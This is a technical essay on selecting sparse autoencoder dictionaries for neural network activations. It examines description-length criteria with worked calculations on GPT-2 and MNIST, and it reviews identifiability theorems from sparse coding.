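Counting bits can reverse the L0 ranking. In the earlier two-feature example, $f_1$ occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs and with $f_2$ on another 40 percent. A dictionary of $f_1$ and $f_2$ has an L0 of 1.2, compared with 0.8 for a dictionary of $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, and both can reconstruct every input exactly. Because the features have fixed strengths, the sender only has to report whether each latent is active.

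In the first dictionary, the latents are active on 80 and 40 percent of inputs, which takes $0.72 + 0.97 = 1.69$ bits to describe. In the second, each is active on 40 percent, which takes $0.97 + 0.97 = 1.94$ bits. The dictionary of separate features has the shorter description even though more of its latents are active on average, because an event that happens 80 percent of the time is more predictable than one that happens 40 percent of the time, a difference that L0 doesn't measure.

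### GPT-2 in bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a simpler formula that does not require the distribution of each latent's values. If each value takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $D$ latents, the description length is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

One published calculation uses a public autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its value and 14.6 bits to identify which latent it is, or $7 + 14.6 = 21.6$ bits, so a token takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activation values at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

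Under this formula, a wider dictionary must use fewer active latents to shorten the description. Doubling the width to 50,000 adds one bit for each active latent, or 65 bits in all, and removing one active latent from the wider dictionary saves 22.6 bits. The wider dictionary therefore gives a shorter description only if it achieves the same error with an L0 of 62 or less. A width of one million would require an L0 of about 52.

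The researchers' third case is the lookup table with $50{,}257^{128}$ latents. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, which appears to be a mistake. Identifying one latent in such a dictionary takes $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257$, or about 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 bits for the value, for a total of 2,006. Multiplying 1,999 by 7 instead of adding gives the published figure.

| Representation | Calculation | Bits per token |
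|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$ | 1,405 |
| Original activations | $768 \times 7$ | 5,376 |
| Lookup table | $1 \times (7 + 1{,}999)$ | 2,006 |

The autoencoder still has the shortest description, but the lookup table is now much shorter than the original activations, not much longer.

The lookup table's description length is also this high only because the table covers every possible sequence. A table with one latent for each activation in a dataset of a billion would need just 30 bits to identify a latent and 7 for its value, far fewer than the autoencoder's 1,405. The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which is a reasonable simplification for the autoencoder but not for a table that grows with the data. Sending the table takes 5,376 bits for each activation it contains. The full two-part code counts these bits, so it rules out the lookup table,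 which takes more bits in total than sending the activations themselves.

The comparison with the original activations is also uneven, as the researchers acknowledge, because the autoencoder explains 93 percent of the variance while the other two representations are treated as exact. If the original activations were also allowed an error of 7 percent, an ideal code would need at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07)$, or 1.9 bits per number. That is about 1,470 bits in total, and less if the numbers are correlated. Most of the apparent saving from 5,376 to 1,405 bits could therefore come from allowing errors.

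On the other hand, 1,405 bits overstates the autoencoder's description length, because the formula counts the bits needed to identify the active latents one at a time, as if their order mattered. If all 25,000 latents are equally common, each firing on 0.26 percent of tokens, an entropy calculation gives about 652 bits to specify which are active. Adding the 455 bits for their values brings the total to 1,107. Differences in how often the latents fire would reduce this further. The autoencoder probably compresses the activations, but these figures don't show by how much.

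### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the full procedure to MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders directly on the images, usually for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and compared settings that gave the same mean squared error on test images. Their tolerance was 0.0150. Rounding each active latent's value to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001.

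The description length was high at both ends of the range and lowest in the middle. In narrow dictionaries with a high L0, it rose linearly with L0 because the latents' values made up most of the message. The latents in these dictionaries were small fragments that could belong to many digits. At the highest L0, they began to look like the broad patterns found by principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't aim for sparsity.

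In wide dictionaries with a low L0, most of the description length came from identifying the active latents. These latents looked like whole digits and resembled particular images in the dataset. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose latents were longer lines or strokes that several digits could share.

This result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting and the procedure found them without human ratings. But calling strokes the right parts is still a human judgement, since MNIST has no list of true features. The minimum also doesn't show that true features exist. The researchers compare it to Anthropic's bounce, but a minimum can appear whenever one term rises with L0 and another rises with width. The bounce in Anthropic's experiment was informative because it occurred at a number the experimenters already knew.

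Measuring error on test images matters as much as counting bits. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a dictionary with one latent for each would need about 16 bits to identify an image and 5 for the value, or 21 in total. Two strokes from a dictionary of 100 would take more, at about 23 bits. Despite its short codes, the dictionary of training images is ruled out because it can't reconstruct new images accurately enough. The researchers therefore say that, for small datasets, the tolerance should apply to the test error.

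They also noticed that the description length seemed to start rising at about the width where more latents stopped firing altogether. If this holds generally, counting these dead latents would be a quick way to find the right width. The researchers did not test this systematically, and they warn that it may depend on the dataset.

### Has anyone used it to choose an autoencoder for a language model?

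The GPT-2 calculation compares a single existing autoencoder with two extremes, and no published study appears to have chosen the width or L0 of a language model's autoencoder by minimising description length. One obstacle is the compute needed for the second step, which requires training many autoencoders to the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training loss so that a single run could minimise it directly, but they leave this for future work.

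The closest later study, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026), also describes an autoencoder as a way of sending activations to a receiver, but it measures the length of a message by the number of active latents. It assumes that the receiver already has the dictionary, so a wider dictionary does not make the message longer.

Under simplified conditions, with perpendicular features of equal strength, they prove that an autoencoder whose latents each match one feature satisfies

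$$\text{L0} + \text{squared error} = \text{average number of features present}.$$

Each correct latent that fires removes exactly one unit of error, but a latent that combines features can remove more. In the two-feature example, replacing $f_2$ with $f_1 + f_2$ lowers the total from 1.2 to 0.8. Minimising this version of the cost would therefore favour the combined latent, although the count in bits favours the separate ones. Mencattini and colleagues argue that researchers need to measure the mixing of features separately, and they test ways of doing so on existing Gemma and GPT-2 autoencoders. They do not propose this version of the cost as a way to find the correct dictionary.

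Two other recent papers use parts of the same calculation for different purposes. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) counts the bits needed for each active latent's index and value, with 12 bits for an index into a dictionary of 4,096. The total measures how much data the agents exchange through a dictionary whose size is already fixed. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets the loss that Zhao and colleagues used for image patches as the sum of three description lengths, for the errors, the coefficients and the dictionary entries. Its penalties are proxies for these lengths rather than actual bit counts, and it uses the method to compress visual representations in models that process images and text.

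Sharkey, who helped develop the five-step method, has since worked on a method meant to minimise the description length of a network's parameters, the fixed numbers it learns in training. AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a podcast interview, discusses this later method. It does not produce a dictionary of activations, so it has no width or L0 to choose.

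## How far does the shortest description depend on the code?

The dictionary with the shortest description can change with the choice of code, even among reasonable codes. Ayonrinde and colleagues code each latent separately because they want people to be able to understand each one on its own. Much of their method's ranking of dictionaries follows from this rule. If the code could use relations between latents, some dictionaries whose descriptions now differ in length would have descriptions of equal length. The selected dictionary can also change with the allowed error, the precision of the latents' values and the amount of data.

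### Understanding latents one at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues call their requirement independent additivity. An explanation has this property if explaining several latents together amounts to explaining each one and adding up the results:

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $e$ is the explanation. For activations, adding up means adding vectors. For words, it usually means listing them, as when "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" make "the big blue bouncy ball".

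They want each latent's contribution to be understandable on its own because people cannot study every combination of latents. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs. A decoder in which latents interact might compress the activations further, but nobody could tell what one latent contributed without knowing the values of the others.

An ordinary autoencoder's decoder meets the requirement, since it adds one vector for each active latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues also conclude that the message's length should be the sum of the lengths for the individual latents, but this doesn't follow, because the sender could compress the list of active latents with a code that uses their correlations, and the receiver could unpack the list and then interpret each latent on its own. A better reason for coding latents separately is that the message's length then includes the repetition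 between two latents that nearly always fire together. Someone who studies latents one at a time learns little from the second of such a pair.

### One latent for a pair of features

Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on 10 percent of inputs, always at the same strength. An autoencoder can have one latent for each feature and activate both when both are present. Alternatively, it can have three latents, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for the pair, which points along the sum of the two features' directions. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly.

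If $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both features are present, L0 is $p_A + p_B$ with two latents and $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$ with three. L0 therefore favours splitting if the features ever occur together.

Counting bits gives a different answer. A latent that is active with probability $p$ takes an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits to report. Two latents take $2H(0.1) = 0.938$ bits. If the features are uncorrelated, they occur together on 1 percent of inputs and each occurs alone on 9 percent, so three latents take

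$$2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.873 + 0.081 = 0.954 \text{ bits}.$$

The two-latent dictionary is slightly shorter. If the features occur together on 8 percent of inputs, each occurs alone on only 2 percent, and three latents take

$$2H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.283 + 0.402 = 0.685 \text{ bits}.$$

The three-latent dictionary now gives a much shorter description. The two dictionaries give equally long descriptions when the features occur together on about 2.5 percent of inputs, a correlation of about 0.16.

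Minimizing description length therefore leads to less splitting than minimizing L0, but only when the features are weakly correlated. If someone built synthetic data from two highly correlated features, A and B, it would produce a latent for the pair, which is wrong if the goal is to recover the original features.

The example favors splitting in two ways. First, the strengths of A and B do not vary independently. If they did, a single latent could not reconstruct the pair exactly. Second, the example assumes that the third latent can be added without giving up another. In a longer version of their work, Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that in a dictionary of fixed width, the latent for the pair takes the place of one that could represent something new and reduce the error. Splitting must then save more bits to be worthwhile.

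### A joint code has no preference

Every input in this example is in one of four states: neither feature, A alone, B alone or both. Either dictionary tells the receiver exactly which state it is. A code that describes the whole state at once therefore needs the same number of bits for both dictionaries:

| Inputs with both features | Latents | L0 | Bits, coded separately | Bits, coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
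| 1% | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 1% | Three | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 |
| 8% | Three | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

In general, the length of the separate code is

$$\sum_i H(z_i) = H(z) + T(z),$$

where $H(z)$ is the length of the best joint code and $T(z)$, called the total correlation, is the cost of ignoring relations between latents. $T(z)$ is zero only if the latents are independent. Since $H(z)$ is the same for both dictionaries, the comparison depends entirely on $T(z)$. With features that occur together on 8 percent of inputs, ignoring relations wastes 0.258 bits with two latents and 0.006 with three.

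So in this example the method measures how close the latents are to statistically independent, not how much information they carry. Independence may be a good property, and an older statistical technique, independent component analysis, searches for it directly. But preferring it is an additional choice that does not follow from Occam's razor alone. Real dictionaries also differ in $H(z)$, because they leave out different things and represent what they keep in different ways.

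### Animals and birds

A second example has one feature that implies another. Suppose that 20 percent of inputs concern an animal and 5 percent concern a bird, which is always also an animal. An ordinary autoencoder can keep L0 at 0.20 by having one latent for birds and one for all other animals. Coded separately, these take

$$H(0.15) + H(0.05) = 0.610 + 0.286 = 0.896 \text{ bits}.$$

The alternative is a latent for every animal, including birds, and another for birds. On inputs about birds both are active, so the expected L0 rises to $p_A + p_B = 0.25$. (The paper's formula adds the probability that an animal is a bird, 0.25 here, instead of $p_B$, which must be a slip.) However, the sender needs to report the bird latent only when the animal latent is active, and a quarter of animals are birds, so the message takes

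$$H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_B/p_A) = H(0.2) + 0.2\,H(0.25) = 0.722 + 0.162 = 0.884 \text{ bits}.$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this hierarchical code is always shorter than separate codes for birds and other animals. The hierarchy never has a lower L0, because it uses two active latents for a bird.

The saving comes from the code, though, rather than the dictionary. Reporting the animal and bird latents separately takes $H(0.2) + H(0.05)$, or 1.008 bits, the longest of the three messages. The original dictionary also takes 0.884 bits if the sender may skip the bird latent whenever the latent for other animals is active.

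This matters for absorption, because a latent for animals that does not activate on birds is an absorbed latent. With separate codes, description length favours absorption whenever the general feature occurs on less than half of inputs, and nearly all features in a language model presumably occur that rarely. In the previous two-feature example, the separate features had the shorter description, but the general feature occurred on 80 percent of inputs.

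Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the hierarchical code because a person can understand each small tree of related latents as a unit. The encoder and decoder must both have the same built-in tree. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a design like this, where a child latent can fire only if its parent does and both contribute to the child's concept. During training, child latents are moved to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly. But someone still has to decide how much structure a tree may contain. If one tree could hold every latent and every relation between them, its code would be the joint code, and there would no longer be a preference between dictionaries that carry the same information.

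### Codes for blocks and neighbours

A code can also use the grouping of directions into blocks. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries in which small groups of directions switch on together, so that one block can represent a whole curve or surface. The sender names each active block once and then gives a position inside it. With three directions per block, naming 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits, while naming the same 48 directions individually out of 12,288 would take about 449 bits.

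Fel and colleagues found that block dictionaries gave shorter descriptions of activations from DINOv3, an image model, than dictionaries of single directions did. The best block size was about three directions for one design and between one and three for another. They trust the overall trend more than any particular size, because the minima in description length were shallow. Part of the advantage comes from being able to name a whole block at once, which an ordinary autoencoder's code can't do even if its latents happen to fire in groups.

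The codes so far also treat each input separately, although neighbouring tokens often share a topic. Suppose a latent is active on 10 percent of tokens, in runs that average 10 tokens. Encoding whether it is active separately for each token takes 0.469 bits per token. A code that takes the previous token into account needs only about 0.126, so latents for lasting topics would need far fewer bits than latents for isolated words.

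Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, find the same assumption in the usual training loss, which doesn't change if you shuffle an image's patches. They added terms that encourage neighbouring patches to share part of their code and to differ in the rest. This improved recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings but made reconstruction somewhat worse. The synthetic images had the kind of spatial structure that the new terms assume, so the result mainly shows that the assumption about neighbours affects which dictionary the SAE learns.

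### Tolerance

Even with a fixed code, the tolerance can change the best dictionary. For example, latents might tile a circle, with only one allowed to fire at a time. The circle doesn't determine the right tolerance, but a tighter one requires more latents, and each doubling of their number adds one bit to the message.

Fel and colleagues set the tolerance according to how the activations would be used. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and gave them to simple predictors trained on the originals. The predictors classified images and divided them into regions almost as well until the error reached about 20 percent of the variance. They kept 95 percent of their accuracy at estimating depth only if the error was no more than about 10 percent. Setting the tolerance this way is less arbitrary, but it makes the choice depend on the task. Blocks had shorter descriptions at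 all four error levels they tested, from 1 to 20 percent, so their main conclusion held.

The best dictionary can also depend on whether the tolerance applies to the activations or to the language model's predictions. Suppose an activation contains a feature of strength 3 that the rest of the network ignores and a perpendicular feature of strength 1 that determines the next word. Leaving out the weak feature adds 1 to the squared error, and leaving out the strong one adds 9. A limit on the squared error would therefore favour keeping the strong feature, while a limit on the change in predictions would favour keeping the weak one. Tests with rounded activations don't fully show how an autoencoder's errors would affect predictions, because rounding spreads small errors over every direction, while an autoencoder may omit a feature completely.

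### Precision and the amount of data

More precise values make every active latent more expensive, which favours wide dictionaries with a low L0. Take the simple formula from the GPT-2 calculation, $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$, and suppose that two autoencoders have the same error. One has 1,024 latents and an L0 of 40, and the other has 65,536 latents and an L0 of 28:

| Bits per value | 1,024 latents, L0 of 40 | 65,536 latents, L0 of 28 |
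|---|---|---|
| 3 | 520 | 532 |
| 4 | 560 | 560 |
| 7 | 680 | 644 |

In the five-step method, the tolerance determines the precision, but Ayonrinde and colleagues use one precision for all latents. A reader suggested giving each latent its own precision, because the network might use some latents only as on-off switches and others in fine detail. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that an entropy-based code is already short for a latent with only two values. That is true, but a latent used only as a switch can still take many values, and the code would then use extra bits to describe variation that doesn't matter.

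The amount of data determines how much the dictionary adds to the description length per input. For GPT-2, sending one latent's direction takes 5,376 bits, as many as sending an activation. In the splitting example, the third latent saves 0.253 bits per input when the features occur together on 8 percent of inputs, so it shortens the total message after about 21,000 inputs. When they occur together on 3 percent, it saves only 0.012 bits per input and needs about 460,000 inputs. At 3 percent, two latents would therefore give the shorter total message for 100,000 activations, and three would for a billion.

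Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which amounts to assuming unlimited data. This removes one arbitrary choice, but also any direct penalty for rare latents. Counting those bits would restore the penalty, but the best width might then keep growing with the dataset, as it could with the penalty that Zhao and colleagues put on each dictionary entry.

These choices don't always matter. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used description length to compare block sizes for models that predict road scenes and plan how to drive. The same size gave the shortest description at every error level, and in 216 variations of the number of bits counted for storage, the number of tokens sharing those bits and the treatment of noise. This is good evidence for that block size in that family of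 dictionaries, but the comparison didn't test codes that use other relations between the blocks.

### Can description length choose L0 at a fixed width?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length cannot choose an L0 for a given width, because the autoencoders being compared must have nearly the same reconstruction error. At a fixed width, changing L0 normally changes the error. Several values of L0 may keep the error within the tolerance, but the lowest will usually give the shortest description, so choosing the tolerance more or less determines L0.

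The objection is weaker if the width can also vary, since many combinations of width and L0 give the same error and the method can compare them. But limits on memory and computing time often fix the width in advance.

One possible answer is to compare whole rate-distortion curves instead of single points. Rounding an autoencoder's values to different precisions gives its curve, with a message length and an error at each precision. If one autoencoder had the shortest message at every error, it would be the best choice however much error was acceptable. Dictionaries of the true size came close to this in Anthropic's "bounce" on synthetic data.

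At a fixed width, however, the curves for different L0 values will usually cross. Suppose two autoencoders each have 16,384 latents. Before their values are rounded, the first has an L0 of 20 and an error of 20 percent, and the second has an L0 of 40 and an error of 10 percent. If a tolerance of 25 percent allows 3 bits per value in the first, its message takes $20 \times (14 + 3) = 340$ bits. In the second, naming the latents alone takes $40 \times 14 = 560$ bits. But only the second can meet a tolerance of 15 percent. The curves show the best L0 for each tolerance, but not which tolerance to use. When a reader asked whether such curves cross, Ayonrinde and colleagues expected that they would if each autoencoder used a constant number of bits, but they had not tested it rigorously.

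A loose tolerance can also bring back the problem of mixed latents. In the 50-feature experiment, the autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, and each feature that the correct dictionary left out added about 0.8 to its error. To match the autoencoder's error, the correct dictionary would need roughly 7.6 active latents. With 7 bits per value, the simple formula gives about 96 bits for the correct dictionary and 63 for the mixed one. An entropy calculation could narrow the gap, but minimizing description length would probably still lead to the wrong dictionary at this tolerance.

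Mencattini and colleagues use L0 as the length of a message. They point out that requiring each latent to match one feature can never improve the best trade-off between L0 and error. In their synthetic data with 20 features in six dimensions, stricter limits on mixing features moved the whole trade-off curve towards higher L0 and higher error.

Fel and colleagues answer the objection more directly by including the reconstruction error in the message, as Ramírez and Sapiro did for image patches. Their total for an activation $x$ is

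$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{L(D)}{N}.$$

The four terms are the bits needed to specify which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active, their coordinates $z$, the residual $r$ that the blocks leave unexplained, and the dictionary $D$, whose bits are divided across $N$ tokens. A block size of one gives an ordinary dictionary of single directions. Because a larger residual takes more bits, autoencoders of the same width no longer need equal errors to be compared, and the formula can be used to choose between values of L0.

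Counting the bits for the residual removes the need for equal reconstruction, but the best L0 still depends on the tolerance, $\delta$, which sets how accurately the receiver must recover the activation. Making $\delta$ four times smaller adds one bit for each active coordinate and one for each dimension of the residual, as long as their variances are well above $\delta$. At fine tolerances, the increase for the residual is the same for every candidate, because the residual always has 768 dimensions, but candidates with more active latents need more extra bits for their coordinates. At a fine enough tolerance, the shortest message therefore uses no latents and sends the activation directly.

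### The choosing problem

Even after someone has fixed the dictionary, there may be several ways to write the same activation. Suppose that a dictionary contains the directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3 = f_2 - \alpha f_1$, ignoring the rescaling needed to give $f_3$ a length of one. Then

$$f_1 + f_2 = (1+\alpha)\,f_1 + f_3.$$

Both sides use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly, so they have the same L0 and reconstruction error. If the descriptions of $f_2$ and $f_3$ differ, the same activation has two different explanations, which is the choosing problem. The encoder will produce one of them, but a different encoder trained for the same decoder might produce the other.

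An L1 penalty would break the tie by preferring smaller values, but it adds a third criterion that needs its own justification. Description length can break the tie by preferring common values. Suppose $\alpha = 3$ and the latent for $f_1$, when active, has the value 1 in half of cases and 4 in one of every 64. Reporting the 1 takes 1 bit, and reporting the 4 takes 6. If $f_2$ and $f_3$ take the same number of bits to report, writing the activation as $f_1 + f_2$ saves 5 bits. The argument for description length is that it generally selects a single option using only two criteria, accuracy and conciseness.

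A Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents contains three that roughly fit the pattern, with $\alpha$ at about 0.01. The automatic descriptions of $f_1$ and $f_2$ mention only symbols, while the description of $f_3$ mentions expressions of inability. But because $\alpha$ is so small, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are almost the same direction, so the example may be better evidence of unreliable descriptions than of two real alternatives. Description length would also barely distinguish the alternatives, since values of 1 and 1.01 would usually round to the same number. The choice would then depend on which of $f_2$ and $f_3$ fires more often.

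How often $f_2$ and $f_3$ fire depends on the sender's earlier choices. If the sender always uses $f_2$ for such activations, $f_2$ becomes common and takes fewer bits to report, while $f_3$ becomes rare and takes more. If the sender always uses $f_3$, the reverse happens. Under either habit, the sender's choice can look like the shorter one when we examine one activation at a time. To find which habit gives the shorter description, we would have to compare the total message lengths for the whole dataset, and these could still be equal.

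## When does mathematics guarantee a unique dictionary?

Several theorems guarantee a unique dictionary if each activation is an exact sum of a few directions from a fixed set and the features occur in varied enough combinations. Language-model activations probably violate some of these conditions. The theorems address two separate questions: whether an activation has only one sparse code in a given dictionary, and whether a set of activations allows only one dictionary.

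### One code for a given dictionary

The choosing problem arises because $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3 = f_2 - \alpha f_1$ lie in one plane, so any of them can be built from the other two. In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) use a quantity called the spark to explain when this can happen. The spark is the smallest number of the dictionary's directions that are linearly dependent, which is 3 here.

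If two different codes rebuild the same activation, their difference is a combination of directions that adds up to zero. That combination must involve at least as many directions as the spark. The difference between two codes with $k$ active latents each involves at most $2k$ directions, so if $k$ is less than half the spark, no other code with $k$ active latents can rebuild the same activation. With a spark of 3, this guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active latent.

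Finding the spark requires a search through subsets of the dictionary, so a simpler test uses the coherence $\mu$. Suppose that $s$ directions of length one are dependent, so that $\sum_i c_i w_i = 0$, and that $c_1$ is the largest coefficient in size. Taking the inner product with $w_1$ gives

$$|c_1| = \Big|\sum_{i \ge 2} c_i\,(w_i \cdot w_1)\Big| \le (s-1)\,\mu\,|c_1|,$$

so $s$ is at least $1 + 1/\mu$. The spark is therefore at least this large, and halving it gives the Donoho–Elad condition for a unique code:

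$$\text{L0} < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big),$$

where L0 is the number of latents active on the input in question.

Nguyen and Shin (2013), in *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, give the lower limit on coherence for a dictionary with more latents than dimensions, known as the Welch bound. For the dictionaries that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 32,768 latents in 2,304 dimensions, it is

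$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{30{,}464}{2{,}304 \times 32{,}767}} \approx 0.0201.$$

Even with the best possible arrangement of directions, the Donoho–Elad condition then guarantees a unique code only if L0 is below 25.4, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an L0 of about 200 for this model. The limit is much lower for trained dictionaries, because the most similar pair of latents determines the coherence of the whole dictionary. If that pair has a cosine of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.5.

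Codes with 200 active latents may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for the worst arrangement of directions with a given coherence. Bruckstein and colleagues note that if a dictionary's entries are random, any $d$ directions are linearly independent with probability 1. In 2,304 dimensions, every code with up to 1,152 active latents is then unique.

That result concerns exact reconstruction. An autoencoder leaves some error, so it needs the stronger guarantee that different codes produce clearly different activations. The lower restricted isometry property provides this by requiring

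$$\|W_{\text{dec}}\,v\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\|$$

for every $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Two codes whose reconstructions differ by $\epsilon$ can then differ by at most $\epsilon/\gamma$. Random dictionaries usually have this property if $d$ is larger than some constant times $k\ln(m/k)$. With 200 of 32,768 latents active, $k\ln(m/k)$ is about 1,020, so whether 2,304 dimensions are enough depends on the constant.

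### One dictionary for the activations

A dictionary can be unique only up to trivial changes, such as reordering the latents or doubling a direction and halving its values. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that enough activations determine both the dictionary and the codes up to such changes.

The idea is easiest to see when two features are active on every input. Activations that contain $f_1$ and $f_2$ in varying strengths lie in one plane, and those that contain $f_2$ and $f_3$ lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of $f_2$. Any other dictionary of the same size that uses two latents per input has to reproduce all these planes, and therefore the lines where they meet. If $f_2$ occurred only with $f_1$, there would be only one plane, and many pairs of directions could span it.

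The theorem requires every combination of $k$ features to occur, but the features need not be statistically independent. It assumes that $k$ and the dictionary size $m$ are known, that reconstruction is exact, and that the true dictionary gives each activation only one code with $k$ active entries. If $k$ is set too low, the theorem doesn't apply, and the correct dictionary may not even be a local minimum.

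The guarantee also needs a lot of data. Hillar and Sommer's random construction uses $k+1$ activations for each combination of $k$ features out of $m$, or $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ in total. For 50 features with 11 active, that is about 450 billion activations. For 32,768 features with 200 active, it is about $10^{530}$. These numbers are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, and Hillar and Sommer say they could probably be reduced.

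Other theorems need far less data because they assume that features occur at random. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l_1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, build on a 2010 result by Gribonval and Schnass for dictionaries with as many entries as dimensions. In Gribonval and Schnass's model, each entry is active independently of the others, and its strength is normally distributed with mean zero. The learner looks for the dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly with the lowest L1 total. If the true directions are dissimilar enough, the true dictionary is a local minimum given on the order of $d\log d$ activations.

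Wu and Yu found a nearly exact limit on how many entries can be active, on average, before the true dictionary generally stops being a local minimum. This limit is about a constant times $1/\mu^2$, while the Donoho–Elad limit grows only as $1/\mu$. At a coherence of 0.02, $1/\mu^2$ is 2,500 and $1/\mu$ is 50, so random data can be much more favourable than the worst case.

A local minimum does not rule out a better dictionary elsewhere. Spielman, Wang and Wright proved in 2012 that random sparse activations, again on the order of $d\log d$ of them, can determine the dictionary globally, and they gave an efficient algorithm to find it. They also assumed independent coefficients with random signs and a dictionary with $d$ entries.

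None of these three results requires the user to know L0 in advance, although the data must be sparse enough. They remove the need to choose L0 by requiring exact reconstruction, and they fix the width at $d$, which excludes superposition. Fixing the width also makes the first question trivial, because a dictionary of $d$ independent directions gives every activation exactly one code.

### When the width and L0 are unknown

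Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, come closest to a theorem that would determine both the sparsity level and the dictionary size. Suppose that $M$ features reproduce every activation exactly, with at most $K$ active at once, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Suppose also that the true dictionary and its competitors all have the lower restricted isometry property. Then no other dictionary can reproduce the activations with fewer than $K$ active latents, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must have at least $2K$ active on some input.

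This excludes a finite lookup table, which can't contain every strength in a continuous range, but not wider dictionaries that use $K$ or more latents. $K$ is also the maximum number of active features rather than the average, so it could be much larger than the true L0.

A real autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features and reconstructs imperfectly. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with $m$ latents approximately recovers any feature that is frequent enough relative to the combined frequency of all features outside the $m$ most frequent. The result requires the dictionary to use the right $K$ and to have an error within a constant factor of the best possible. It is compatible with hedging, which should be slight when the omitted features are rare.

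The number of features the theorem guarantees can be small. If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls as $i^{-1.5}$, the guaranteed number grows as the cube root of the width. For a width of 32,768 latents, that is 32 times an unknown constant. Autoencoders in the paper's simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

Features that form a hierarchy need a separate theorem, because a child feature never occurs without its parent. Write $a_p$ and $a_c$ for the directions of the parent and child, and $z_p$ and $z_c$ for their strengths. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

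$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p).$$

Both sides have the same latents active on every input, but the child's direction differs between them. The activations therefore can't determine that direction, and the theorem guarantees only that latents fire on the right inputs.

A negative $\lambda$ would be worse. With $\lambda = -1$ and equal strengths, absorption occurs because the parent's latent is zero whenever the child is present. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, in which case $\lambda = -1$ would make the parent's latent negative. Their guarantee against absorption therefore depends on how strongly a network represents a specific concept, such as "short", compared with a general one, such as "starts with S".

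Tests of the theory used two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector, and TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis.

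These results are good evidence that the autoencoders find something stable in the data. But a match required a cosine of only 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and autoencoders that made the same mistakes would also match. In one case, the latent for texts starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest widths. The decline disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same L0 as the largest ones, so some apparent effects of width may come from an L0 that was too low.

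### Stricter conditions on co-occurrence

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, also allow the number of features to be unknown. They treat two dictionaries as equivalent if one only splits the other's features into several parts. The smallest such dictionary is then unique up to small errors. To use this result, a user would still have to know that a dictionary was the smallest.

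Their theorem needs no probability model, but it limits how often features occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. For 32,768 features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.55 percent. If 200 of them were active per input, all equally common and independent, the share would be 0.61 percent, which is too high. Among inputs that contain a child feature, the share that also contain its parent is 100 percent. The theorem also requires the number of active features per input to stay bounded as $n$ grows.

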